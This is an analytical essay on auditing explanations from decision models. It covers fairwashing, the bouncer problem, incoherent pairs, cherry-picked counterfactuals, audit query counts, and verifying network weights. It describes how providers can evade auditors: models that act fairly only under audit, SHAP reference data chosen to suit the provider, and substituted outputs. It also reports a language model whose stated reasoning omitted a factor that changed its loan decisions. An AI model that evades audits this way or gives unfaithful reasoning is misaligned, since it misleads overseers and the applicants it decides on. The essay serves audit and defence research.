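# Can outside auditors detect manipulated AI explanations by reviewing code, and what limits such audits

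## Explanations, auditors and levels of access

Banks, employers and public authorities use computer models to make decisions about people, and many of them have to explain those decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires them to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The provider is the organization that runs such a system and issues the explanations, and an auditor is an outside examiner who tests the provider's claims. The provider's interests differ from those of the auditor and of the person who receives the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a developer debugging a model, who benefits from an accurate explanation, with a bank that has refused a loan. The applicant may use the bank's explanation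 to contest the refusal, so the bank has a motive to give one that nobody can contest.

Suppose a lender looks at each applicant's income x, on a scale from 0 to 10, and group membership a, which is 0 or 1. An applicant with x = 5 and a = 1 asks for a loan. The lender refuses and tells her that her income was too low. Another applicant, with x = 5 and a = 0, gets the loan. The reason given to the refused applicant sounds sensible, concerns her own file and fits the outcome. It may even be true in a sense, since a higher income might have got her the loan. But she cannot tell from it that the same income was enough for somebody else.

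### Models, weights and code

The lender's decision model is a trained model that turns data about a case into a decision or a score. Suppose it is a neural network. The network multiplies x and a by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the results to another layer that does the same, until a single score comes out. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares the network's scores with the outcomes of past loans and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

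Programmers write the code that trains the network, applies it to new applicants and produces the explanations. An auditor who reads the code that applies the network can see how many layers it has and which features it uses as inputs, but can learn almost nothing about what the network has learned. The same code can run a network that ignores the feature a and one that decides by a alone, because the two differ in their weights. The lender's model needs only a handful of weights, while a large language model has billions.

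In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show that one training procedure can produce very different classifiers. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on five inputs, including group membership, each on 5,000 cases from its own artificial population. They varied one setting across eleven values, from −0.8 to 0.8. Positive values penalised any gap between the average predictions for the two groups and negative values rewarded it, so the size of the gap varied widely across classifiers. An auditor with the training program and its settings would have noticed a negative value and been suspicious, but would still have had to examine the trained classifier to learn the size of the gap.

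### What counts as an explanation

Most explanations of decision models are post-hoc, meaning a separate method computes them after the decision. A feature attribution scores how much each input counted towards the decision. The refused applicant might read that income accounted for nearly all of the refusal and group membership for almost none. Two common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME queries the model on many altered copies of the applicant's file and fits a simple, readable model to the outputs. SHAP compares the applicant with other people from a reference population.

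A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant who learns that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is correct, but the lender doesn't tell her that she would also have succeeded if she were a man. A single decision often has many correct counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 per person with a common type of model on a standard German credit dataset.

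Language models explain themselves through stated reasoning, also called the chain of thought, which is text that sets out how the model reaches an answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the company Anthropic, act as a loan officer. In one pair of applications with the same finances, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned religion. It described the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The average effect was modest, with the model approving applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. Unlike with LIME or SHAP, an auditor has no separate explanation program to review or run again.

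### Four forms of manipulation

Explanation manipulation means making explanations hide what drives a system's decisions. Researchers call it fairwashing when the purpose is to make an unfair system look fair, and the term also covers doctored answers to an audit. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) lists demonstrations that several types of explanation can be manipulated, whether they explain a whole model or a single decision, or use examples, images or counterfactuals.

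The crudest way to manipulate explanations is to invent a reason for each case. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the provider to a doorman who turns people away for their skin colour but gives each of them another reason. An explanation of one decision has to fit only one person, and some innocent rule will always fit. For example, "We refuse incomes below 6" fits the applicant with x = 5 and a = 1. She can check that the reason refers to her data and agrees with the outcome, but she cannot tell from her one case whether the lender applies the rule to anybody else.

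A provider can also leave the model unchanged and choose whichever accepted explanation method or result suits it. Suppose the lender runs SHAP with a reference population made up entirely of applicants with a = 1. Group membership then never differs between the refused applicant and the reference population, so it receives no share of the refusal, and income receives whatever attribution there is. Bordt and colleagues built a toy case in which changing the reference population moved the attribution almost completely from one feature to another. Providers can also choose selectively among counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the provider's real criterion for choosing among the candidates, and they show how a provider can hide this by announcing a different criterion afterwards. In their example, two standard criteria lead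 to different choices among five counterfactuals for a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 a year. The counterfactual with the fewest changes changes her to a man with an income of €28,000. The one with the shortest distance on rescaled features changes her to a woman of 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000, so gender no longer appears in the explanation.

It takes more effort to alter the model so that the explanation method misreports it. LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial applicants, many of whom resemble no real one. The model's outputs for these applicants don't affect actual customers, so the provider can change them to manipulate the explanation. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) compares models that behave fairly only under audit to cars built to cheat emissions tests. Bordt and colleagues think code review could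 in principle catch some explicit attacks of this kind, but they are much less hopeful about detecting a provider that has merely picked one plausible model over another.

The remaining form of manipulation is choosing among equally accurate models. Such models can rely on different features, so a provider can train many of them and keep the one whose explanation it prefers. Sharma and colleagues tested how much choice this gives a provider on 23 public datasets. They trained an ordinary model on each, noted the feature that SHAP ranked highest, and had an automated tool search for alternative models for an hour. On about a third of the datasets, that feature stayed in the top three in every more accurate model. On a similar share, almost every more accurate model had different top features. The opportunity for manipulation therefore depends heavily on the data. Where it exists, a provider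 can exploit it using only steps that an honest analyst might also take.

### Honest error and plain falsification

An explanation can mislead without having been manipulated. A medical model trained on age and blood pressure may point to age when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output, even within the data it uses. In their view, each attribution method rests on its own assumptions, and competent people applying different methods in good faith will get different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim that the omissions they found in stated reasoning were deliberate. Manipulation requires intent, and an auditor looking at a bad explanation usually has no direct evidence of intent.

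Falsification is at the other end, where the provider misreports its decisions or its answers to an audit. For example, the lender might receive a test query for x = 5 and a = 1 and return the model's response to x = 5 and a = 0. Goyal and colleagues study this kind of substitution. It differs from the four forms above because it gives the auditor a false record of what the model did, while in those four the recorded decisions can all be genuine. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, add a practical reason for the distinction. Fabricated outputs can bring severe penalties, but a provider can describe an edited model as "post-processing" and a self-serving search as "model search" without quite lying.

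### Three claims to test

The lender makes at least three claims when it says "our system refused you because your income was too low", and evidence for one may give no support to the others.

One claim is that the explanation came from the declared method and model. An auditor can test it by running the method again with the same settings and comparing the results. However, the SHAP run with the one-sided reference population would pass this test, because it would give the same result every time. Hinns and colleagues also warn that reproducing an explanation does not rule out that the provider withheld others.

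Another claim is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually drove the decision. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that calls for an explanation that "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". If there is no unique reason, nobody can fully certify that an explanation meets this standard, but particular explanations can still fail it. Le Merrer and Trédan divide the input into a permitted part p and a forbidden part f, and call a model C legitimate only if changing the forbidden part never changes the decision, that is, if C(p, f) = C(p, f′) for every p and any two values f and f′. The lender's model approves (5, 0) and refuses (5, 1). This single comparison shows that the model uses group membership and that an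 explanation based on income alone omits a decisive factor.

The last claim is that the audited system is the one in use. Auditors of large commercial models have trouble verifying even this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that providers under heavy load switch without notice to weaker models or to compressed copies with less precise weights, and that updates during an evaluation have invalidated earlier results. The lender could pass a review with a model that ignores a, then keep using the old one to make decisions.

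### Levels of access

Which of these claims an auditor can test depends on what the provider hands over.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it allows in the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers to inputs of the auditor's choice | Submit x = 5 with a = 0 and with a = 1, and compare |
| Code | The programs that train and run the model and produce the explanations | See whether a goes into the model, and how the explanation method works |
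| Weights | The learned numbers, and with them every intermediate result | Compute the decision for any x and a without asking the lender |
| Training data and records | Past cases, settings, logs of development | Retrain the model; find out how many others the lender tried, if it kept a record |
| The running service | The system that answers customers, with its versions and logs | Check whether the reviewed model made the refusal on file |

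Access to a model's outputs alone is called black-box access, and access to its weights is also called white-box access. One level of access need not include another, so an auditor may have the code without the weights, or the weights without the data. Casper and colleagues class source code, documentation and training data as "outside-the-box" access, separate from the model's internals, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count training data as part of white-box access. Definitions of "grey-box" access differ even more. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as some intermediate results, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to the logs and settings of a deployed service without the weights. A report that an audit had grey-box access is therefore of little use unless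 the auditor lists what was available. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state separately their access to the model, the information they received about it and the time they had, which can be less than a week.

Even the lowest level of access is useful. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, as the comparison of (5, 0) with (5, 1) does. This seems right for finding discrimination, but such tests do not show whether the lender's explanations in other cases are true.

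Code and records are separate rows because a provider can choose among models it has not tampered with. Chou and colleagues reason that an auditor with the code and training data can expose a model whose weights were edited by hand, because the code leads back to the unedited original. But if the provider trained hundreds of models and kept a convenient one, the code and data will reproduce exactly that model, and the auditor will find nothing wrong. To detect the selection, the auditor needs a list of the discarded models or, better, a plan for the search that the provider filed before starting it. Providers resist much of this disclosure, citing trade secrecy and privacy.

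The running service needs its own row because a file of weights does not record which customers it served. To connect the refusal on file with the model under review, the auditor needs logs that link each decision to a model version, and a reason to trust them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proof of model version among the open problems of their field because an investigator who sees only outputs may be unable to reproduce any of them after an unannounced update, even with every answer saved alongside its date and the version number the provider gave.

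## Why a false explanation is hard to prove false

The refused applicant, with income x = 5 and group membership a = 1, has one decision and one explanation, that her income was too low. Le Merrer and Trédan turned their comparison with a lying doorman into a precise question, which they call the bouncer problem. Can a user tell whether the model uses forbidden features by sending a certain number of queries and getting a decision and an explanation for each?

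### What one explanation lets a user check

A "forbidden" feature here is any feature the provider does not want to explain, perhaps because the law bars its use, it is a business secret, or customers could exploit it. An explanation, in this setting, is a rule that gives the same decision whenever the stated reason holds, such as "We refuse incomes below 6". If the applicant knew that the lender applied this rule to everybody, she would have proof that her group membership made no difference, because anyone else with her income would have received the same answer.

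A person who receives an explanation can check its stated rule only against her own case. Le Merrer and Trédan require the provider to give a reason that passes this check for every decision. The provider can still give a false explanation for any single case, because there is always a model that uses only permitted features and gives that person the same decision.

Half of all possible models that use only permitted features agree with the decision the applicant received. This is because every such model can be paired with an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two agrees with hers. Most of the models that fit would be absurd lending rules, but the provider needs only one that sounds reasonable. An honest lender could have sent her the same decision and explanation, so she can't prove from what she received that the explanation is false.

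### Incoherent pairs

The applicant can sometimes disprove an explanation by comparing her decision with someone else's. If the lender claims to refuse all incomes below 6, and she meets somebody with an income of 5 who got the loan, the claim is false. But real explanations are seldom so complete, and the lender could reply that the other person had been in his job for longer. To rule out such replies, she needs an incoherent pair, which is two inputs that match in every permitted feature but get different decisions, such as (5, 0) and (5, 1). No rule based only on permitted features can produce both decisions, because it would treat the two inputs identically.

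Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a model has an incoherent pair exactly when it uses forbidden features. In an incoherent pair, two inputs with the same permitted features get different decisions, so the forbidden features must have made the difference. If a model has no such pair, inputs with the same permitted features always get the same decision, so the decision depends only on those features and the model is legitimate. An auditor who tried every possible input would therefore always find an incoherent pair if the provider was hiding its use of a forbidden feature.

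Auditors can rarely test every pair. The toy lender uses two features, while a study of Facebook's advertisement explanations reported up to 893. Outsiders may not know the full list of features, in which case they cannot hold the permitted ones constant. Finding one incoherent pair proves that the model uses a forbidden feature, but a long search that finds none only makes this less likely.

The proof also depends on somebody sorting the features correctly into permitted and forbidden ones. In the journal version of their paper, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) set aside the problem of proxies, which are permitted features that stand in for forbidden ones. Suppose the two groups live in separate parts of a city, and the lender replaces a with the applicant's postcode. If postcode counts as permitted, the model has no incoherent pairs, but it may refuse largely the same people as before.

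### How many pairs an auditor has to test

To see how often a search would succeed, Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank clients by 24 features and classes them as good or bad risks. They trained 30 small neural networks, which were right about 77% of the time. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner. For each network, they took 50 clients, replaced each client's forbidden features with those of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the decision flipped, since each flip gives an incoherent pair.

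If each test independently finds a pair with probability p, then n tests all fail to find one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce that probability to 1% or less, the auditor needs ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) tests, rounded up.

| Forbidden feature changed | Decisions that flipped | Pairs for 99% confidence (recalculated) | Pairs printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
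| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 368 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 490 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four at once | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The third column is recalculated from the formula. The 2019 version of the paper gives the higher numbers as the requirement for 99% confidence, but they match 99.9%. Its counts for age and employment also appear to be swapped, since the formula gives 490 for age and 368 for employment at 99.9%. Correcting the confidence level shortens the search by about a third.

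These counts are based on averages, and the networks varied widely. When all four features changed, the mean was 4.25%, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points. For a network one standard deviation below the mean, an auditor would need 409 pairs instead of 107. An auditor does not know p in advance and so cannot set a stopping point. Le Merrer and Trédan got a higher rate, 8.09%, by setting one forbidden feature to a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100, but this produces odd profiles that a provider might recognise as tests.

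They conclude that an isolated user is unlikely to catch the provider. That seems right, because she would have to file a hundred or more loan applications under invented identities, and the provider can block anyone who sends too many. An auditor with black-box access has a much better chance, since a computer can check even 1,704 pairs quickly. The search is shorter still when the question concerns one named applicant, because the auditor keeps her permitted features fixed and varies only the forbidden ones. For the toy lender, this takes one extra query.

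Heavy discrimination is also easier to find than slight discrimination. Le Merrer and Trédan connect their problem to a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that treats a success rate below 80% of another group's as a sign of discrimination. Suppose a share q of applications succeed with a = 0, and a smaller share αq of the same applications succeed with a = 1. If every application that succeeds with a = 1 also succeeds with a = 0, the share that flips is q(1 − α). With q = 50% and α = 0.8, one application in ten flips, and the auditor needs 44 pairs for 99% confidence. With q = 5% and the same α, only one in a hundred flips and the auditor needs 459 pairs, because most applications fail whichever group the applicant belongs to.

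### Known models without a unique explanation

An incoherent pair shows that group membership made a difference, but not how much of the refusal was due to group membership and how much to income, which is what a feature attribution is supposed to measure. If Bordt and colleagues are right that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output, even an expert who knows the model completely cannot settle the question. An explanation method can draw only on how far the applicant lies from the boundary between approval and refusal, how steeply the score changes around her, and how she compares with other people. There are several reasonable ways to summarize this geometry, and they give different results.

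The disagreement appears even in a simple model. Suppose the lender's score is x − 3a, where x is income and a is 1 for applicants in group 1 and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves scores of 4 or more, so (5, 0) passes with 5 and (5, 1) fails with 2. For a score like this, the common form of SHAP multiplies each weight by the gap between the applicant's value and the average in a reference population. If that population is all applicants, with an average income of 6 and half of them in group 1, then the rejected applicant's income contributes 1 × (5 − 6) = −1 and her group membership contributes −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5. Group membership looks like the main reason for the rejection. If the population is only successful applicants, with an average income of 8 and a quarter of them in group 1, income contributes −3 and group membership −2.25, so income looks like the main reason. Both calculations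 are correct, and an honest analyst could defend either population.

Bordt and colleagues identify four sources of freedom, including the reference data and the choice of method. They applied four methods to one prediction by a model that used US census data to estimate whether a person earned more than $50,000. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while an attribution based on DiCE, a tool for generating counterfactuals, ranked capital gains first. Even a single method offers many counterfactuals to choose from, such as the hundred or more per person on the German Credit dataset.

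A method's settings can also change the explanation it produces. LIME's result depends on how many altered copies of the file it makes and how close they stay to the original. The result of a counterfactual method depends on how it measures distance. Researchers have proposed principled defaults for some of these settings, which narrows the range but leaves many defensible combinations.

Finally, whoever builds the model has some freedom in where exactly to place its decision boundary, and this can change the explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model on a dataset of diabetes patients. The models had similar accuracy (71% and 74%) and agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for patients on whom they agreed. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another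 of similar accuracy. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same type of model trained on random labels.

Simple checks will expose a useless explanation method, such as one that gives the same output whatever the model does. But Bordt and colleagues see no way to establish which of two reasonable explanations is "more correct". They liken it to asking which of two ways of grouping the same data is the right one. Hinns and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to detect cherry-picked counterfactuals. Even with full access to the procedure that generated the counterfactuals, they found that cherry-picking often shifted the usual quality measures, such as how few features change, by less than those measures ordinarily vary among valid counterfactuals.

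*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that useful explanations of single decisions cannot exist for arbitrarily complex functions. The proof assumes perfectly computed explanations, so better software would not help, and it applies to honest providers as well as dishonest ones. But an auditor who knows that a model is simple can learn much more from each explanation.

An auditor can still refute a definite claim about the decisions, such as "group membership played no part". A provider is much safer saying "income was the main reason", because whether that is true depends on choices that nobody has fixed.

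### Testing the decisions instead

Bordt and colleagues advise auditors to ignore the explanations and test the decisions, because even the most basic check, whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, requires querying the model. An auditor who can query the model can look for discrimination directly, using test cases and fairness measures of her own choosing. Bordt and colleagues do not claim that queries can settle every legal question, and they leave open which ones queries can settle.

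The best counterargument comes from research on how many queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor checking whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature. The auditor looks for two inputs that differ only in that feature but get different decisions. If the feature is forbidden, these are incoherent pairs. The paper finds that honest explanations can greatly shorten this search.

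For a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, one query is enough to show whether group membership affects decisions for every applicant. The auditor submits any input and receives the nearest input that gets the other decision. The shortest route to the boundary always runs in the direction of the weights. For the applicant at (5, 1), with the score x − 3a and the threshold 4, the nearest such input is (5.2, 0.4). Income rises by 0.2 and group membership falls by 0.6, in the same proportion of 1 to −3 as the weights. If the model ignored group membership, that value would stay at 1. However, the theorem lets each feature take any value, and nobody has a group membership of 0.4. If the method can return only inputs that describe possible people, the nearest change may be a small rise in income, and the auditor may miss a weak effect of group membership.

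Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. The explanation lists the questions that led to the decision. On census data, with a tree up to nine questions deep, their auditor needed 11 queries on average to find that the model used gender, against 248 for random testing. On credit default data, with a tree up to 15 deep, the figures were 54 and 905. The gain was smaller on data about forests, where random testing needed 17 queries at most. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the size of the tree. Anchors, explanations that name a range of inputs with the same decision, gave no advantage in the worst case but typically more than halved the number of queries on the census data.

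All of these savings depend on the strong assumptions that the provider returns true decisions and true explanations, that both sides have agreed on the explanation method beforehand, and that the auditor knows the type of model. The lying doorman violates the first assumption, and a modern provider may be unwilling to disclose its model type.

When Yadav and colleagues drop the assumption of honesty, they come close to Bordt's position. If a provider gives true decisions but false anchors, the auditor can sample inputs from the stated range and measure how many get the same decision. Measuring that share to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, requires about 26,500 samples under the bound in their paper. A direct search for a feature that flips 1% of decisions takes 459 pairs and needs no explanations. They therefore recommend the direct search over checking anchors when the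 provider is likely to lie. Counterfactuals are partly easier to check, since one query shows whether the decision changes, but proving that no closer counterfactual exists can be computationally hard.

So the advice to test decisions holds up well against this objection. Its weakness is that the provider also supplies the decisions. Yadav and colleagues concede that an auditor cannot detect a provider that answers every query from an entirely different model, and suggest that a trusted third party hold the model instead. For providers that falsify only some answers, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers mixing in verification queries, whose correct answers the auditor already knows, for example from using the provider's public service as a customer. One altered answer to such a query exposes the provider.

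How well this works depends on whether the provider can recognise the verification queries. Suppose the lender falsifies one answer in ten at random, and the auditor has hidden 20 verification queries among the rest. She catches the lender with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the lender can spot each verification query half the time and answers those truthfully, the probability drops to about 64%. The paper therefore also proposes an "oblivious" protocol, designed to stop the provider from tailoring its changes to the questions in the audit.

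Popoola and Sheppard (2026) make a more sweeping claim in Proposition 1 of *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They state that explanation methods with access only to inputs and outputs cannot certify fair explanations. They call explanations fair if, among people alike in all relevant features, the distribution of explanations is the same for every group. According to the proposition, one model can meet this standard and another fail it even though the method gives identical explanation distributions for both. If that means identical explanations for every input, the claim contradicts itself, because the standard depends only on the explanations and so both models would pass or both would fail.

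The proof sketch supports a narrower claim. It describes a model that behaves like a fair one on the inputs the method queries but differently on real customers, and no method can detect a difference on inputs it never queries. This is a real limit of black-box audits, which earlier demonstrations of fairwashing had already shown. It does not apply to an auditor who can read the code or the weights.

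## What reading the code and weights can prove

An auditor who has the lender's programs and weights can check more than the inputs she has time to submit. She can start from the letter that told the applicant her income was too low, find the program that wrote it, trace that program back to the decision model, and calculate what the model does at every income. A thorough review has four steps, and a provider may pass some and fail others.

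### A review in four steps

The auditor first traces the code that returns the explanation. In an honest system, the program runs a method such as SHAP on the decision model and puts the result into the letter to the applicant. If the program takes its reasons from a stock list without consulting the model, the lender is inventing them. Tracing also exposes any step between the method and the letter, such as a filter that deletes group membership from the attributions or a rule that skips every counterfactual that mentions gender. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article, that a reader can find where a program treats some inputs differently from others without running the program. A branch that sends odd-looking applications to a second model would be a strong sign of manipulation, because LIME and SHAP query the model on such applications.

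Even careful readers of code miss problems. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could read, but nobody noticed it for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding such mistakes missed it too. Programmers can also hide malicious behaviour deliberately, and there is an annual contest for programs that do this well enough to escape other programmers' inspection.

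Next, the auditor checks that the explanation program runs on the model, input and settings that produced the decision. The code may be an ordinary copy of SHAP applied to a simplified stand-in for the real model. If the stand-in never receives a, SHAP cannot attribute anything to a. The lender could also replace the applicant's group with a default value before computing the explanation. This check exposes both substitutions, as well as the reference population made up entirely of applicants with a = 1. It is harder to say whether that population was a bad choice, because a refusal has no unique true explanation. The auditor also needs the version numbers of all supporting software because, as Kroll and colleagues warn, the same line of code can do something radically different when a single library changes.

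The third step is to rerun the program on logged cases and compare the results with the letters that customers received. A mismatch means somebody edited the explanation or another program produced it. Checking 459 random letters gives a 99% chance of catching a lender that altered 1% of them. The auditor should get some of the letters from customers, because the lender can rewrite its log.

Random numbers complicate the comparison. LIME alters the applicant's file at random, so two unmanipulated runs can give different explanations unless the lender stored the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. If a decision rests on a flip that came up tails, nobody can prove that the result was improper. A lender can also repeat a random draw thousands of times in a few minutes until it gets an outcome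 it likes. Storing the seed makes the explanation reproducible but does not show how many other seeds the lender tried. The lender can largely remove this doubt by setting a rule for the seed in advance, such as using the application number.

Finally, the auditor sets the explanations aside and tests whether the model depends on forbidden features. This exposes a model that uses group membership, regardless of the reasons given in the letters. It also works on a model altered to mislead SHAP. Such a model may ignore group membership when it evaluates artificial applicants, but it still has to decide real cases by group, and those cases contain incoherent pairs.

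A provider can train many ordinary models, keep the most convenient one, and still pass the first three steps. It can also pass the fourth if that model ignores the forbidden features. An auditor could detect this choice only from the records of the search.

### The lender's weights

Suppose the lender hands over the program that makes its decisions. It has three lines:

```
hidden = relu(W1 · input + b1)
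score  = W2 · hidden
approve if score ≥ 4
```

The function relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first line multiplies the inputs by weights, adds constants and applies relu to each sum. The second line combines the results into a score. This is a generic two-layer network, and the same code could sort medical scans or rank job candidates. The file of weights determines how the network uses income x and group membership a.

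| | Weight on x | Weight on a | Constant | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The score is relu(x) − 3·relu(a + x/10 − 1). Incomes run from 0 to 10, so relu(x) is always x. For an applicant with a = 0, the second unit receives x/10 − 1, which is never above 0, so it outputs 0 and the score is x. The lender approves her if her income is at least 4. For an applicant with a = 1, the second unit receives x/10, and the score is x − 3x/10, or 0.7x. She needs an income of at least 4/0.7, or about 5.71.

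Every income from 4 up to 5.71 therefore gives an incoherent pair. The refused applicant had an income of 5 and scored 3.5. Her income was 0.71 below the threshold for her own group and 1 above the threshold for the other. "Your income was too low" is accurate only if one accepts that her group has to earn more. The calculation also proves that the lender never favours group 1, since no income passes with a = 1 and fails with a = 0.

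An auditor with black-box access would have found an incoherent pair here fairly quickly. If she drew incomes uniformly at random from 0 to 10 and compared the two groups at each, about 17% of her tests would reveal a pair, and 25 tests would give her a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the last weight in the table were −0.1 instead of −3, the threshold for group 1 would be about 4.04, only 0.4% of incomes would give a pair, and she would need 1,138 tests for the same chance. Solving the equations takes the same effort in both cases and gives the exact range of incomes that produce a pair.

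With the weights, the auditor can also check a general rule that the lender states. The rule "We refuse incomes below 6" is false, because the lender approves people with a = 0 whose income is 4 or more. The rule "We approve all incomes of 6 or more" is true for both groups, and she can confirm this without testing any cases.

Small changes to the file can change the answer. If the −3 becomes 0, the second unit no longer affects the score, and the same three lines of code treat both groups identically. If instead the constant −1 becomes −3, the second unit receives at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 and never switches on. The model then ignores group membership even though the weight on a is still 1. An auditor who only looked for a nonzero weight on the forbidden feature would wrongly accuse this lender. Auditors have to work out whether the weight can affect a decision for any possible applicant.

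### Larger networks

Programs called verifiers apply the same reasoning to networks with hundreds of units, which are too large to solve by hand. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, giving 0. Once a verifier fixes a pattern of on and off units, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Standard methods can then quickly find an input that violates a claim or show that none exists for that pattern. To prove the claim for the whole network, the verifier has to rule out a violation in every pattern that can occur.

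Each added unit can double the number of patterns. The lender's two units allow at most four patterns, ten units allow at most 1,024, and 300 units allow at most about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a verifier that avoids most of this work. It adapts the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear constraints. The verifier searches for an input that violates the claim, temporarily letting some units break the relu rule, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after that unit has needed five repairs. After splitting on about a tenth of the units, it could often work out the state of all the others.

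Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. In about eight hours in total, they proved that 42 of the networks never report the way as clear in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. In one network, it found an input for which the advice was inconsistent with the lookup table that the networks were meant to replace. Run times varied greatly even among networks of the same size.

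They also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. An auditor who is given an incoherent pair can confirm it by running the network twice. But no known method can find such violations in a manageable time for every network as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Because this result concerns the worst cases, a particular network may still be easy to check, and a lender with a small model can't use the result as an excuse. It does mean that an auditor can't promise in advance how long a proof will take.

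Another approach is to translate the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to ordinary optimisation software. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, start by calculating a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum z that each unit can receive. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. For every other unit, with output y, they add a switch d that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

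y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·d,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

Setting d to 1 forces y to equal z, and setting d to 0 forces y to equal 0. In the lender's network, unit 1 needs no switch. Unit 2 needs one because its input can be anything from −1 to 1. Once the auditor fixes the applicant's group, unit 2's state is settled too, and it no longer needs a switch.

With this method, Tjeng and colleagues verified image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs. They checked one image at a time for tiny pixel changes that could alter the answer, so their proofs don't cover all possible images. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they found such a change for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. Most units stay on or stay off within such a small region, which makes the check faster. When the team calculated the bounds for any valid image instead of only those near the test image,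 the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting about an hour of initial preparation.

An auditor looking for incoherent pairs has a harder problem because she has to cover all applicants. She also has to compare two runs of the network, so she gives the verifier two copies whose inputs share the permitted features but differ in the forbidden one, and asks it to find a pair of inputs where the first copy approves and the second refuses. Katz and colleagues used the same side-by-side arrangement to check that small changes to any input had little effect on the output. Using two copies doubled the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks.

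Much of the progress since then has come from better bounds. Suppose the auditor wants to prove the lender's claim that it approves all incomes of 6 or more. For applicants with a = 1, the first unit gives between 6 and 10, and the second between 0.6 and 1. A crude calculation combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second, giving a possible score of 6 − 3 = 3, which is below the threshold. But no applicant can produce both values, because the first requires an income of 6 and the second an income of 10. A better calculation accounts for both units' dependence on x and finds that the score is 0.7x, which is at least 4.2. Verifiers that use only rough bounds are fast but sometimes return "unknown". Complete verifiers split the problem further and reach an answer if they run long enough.

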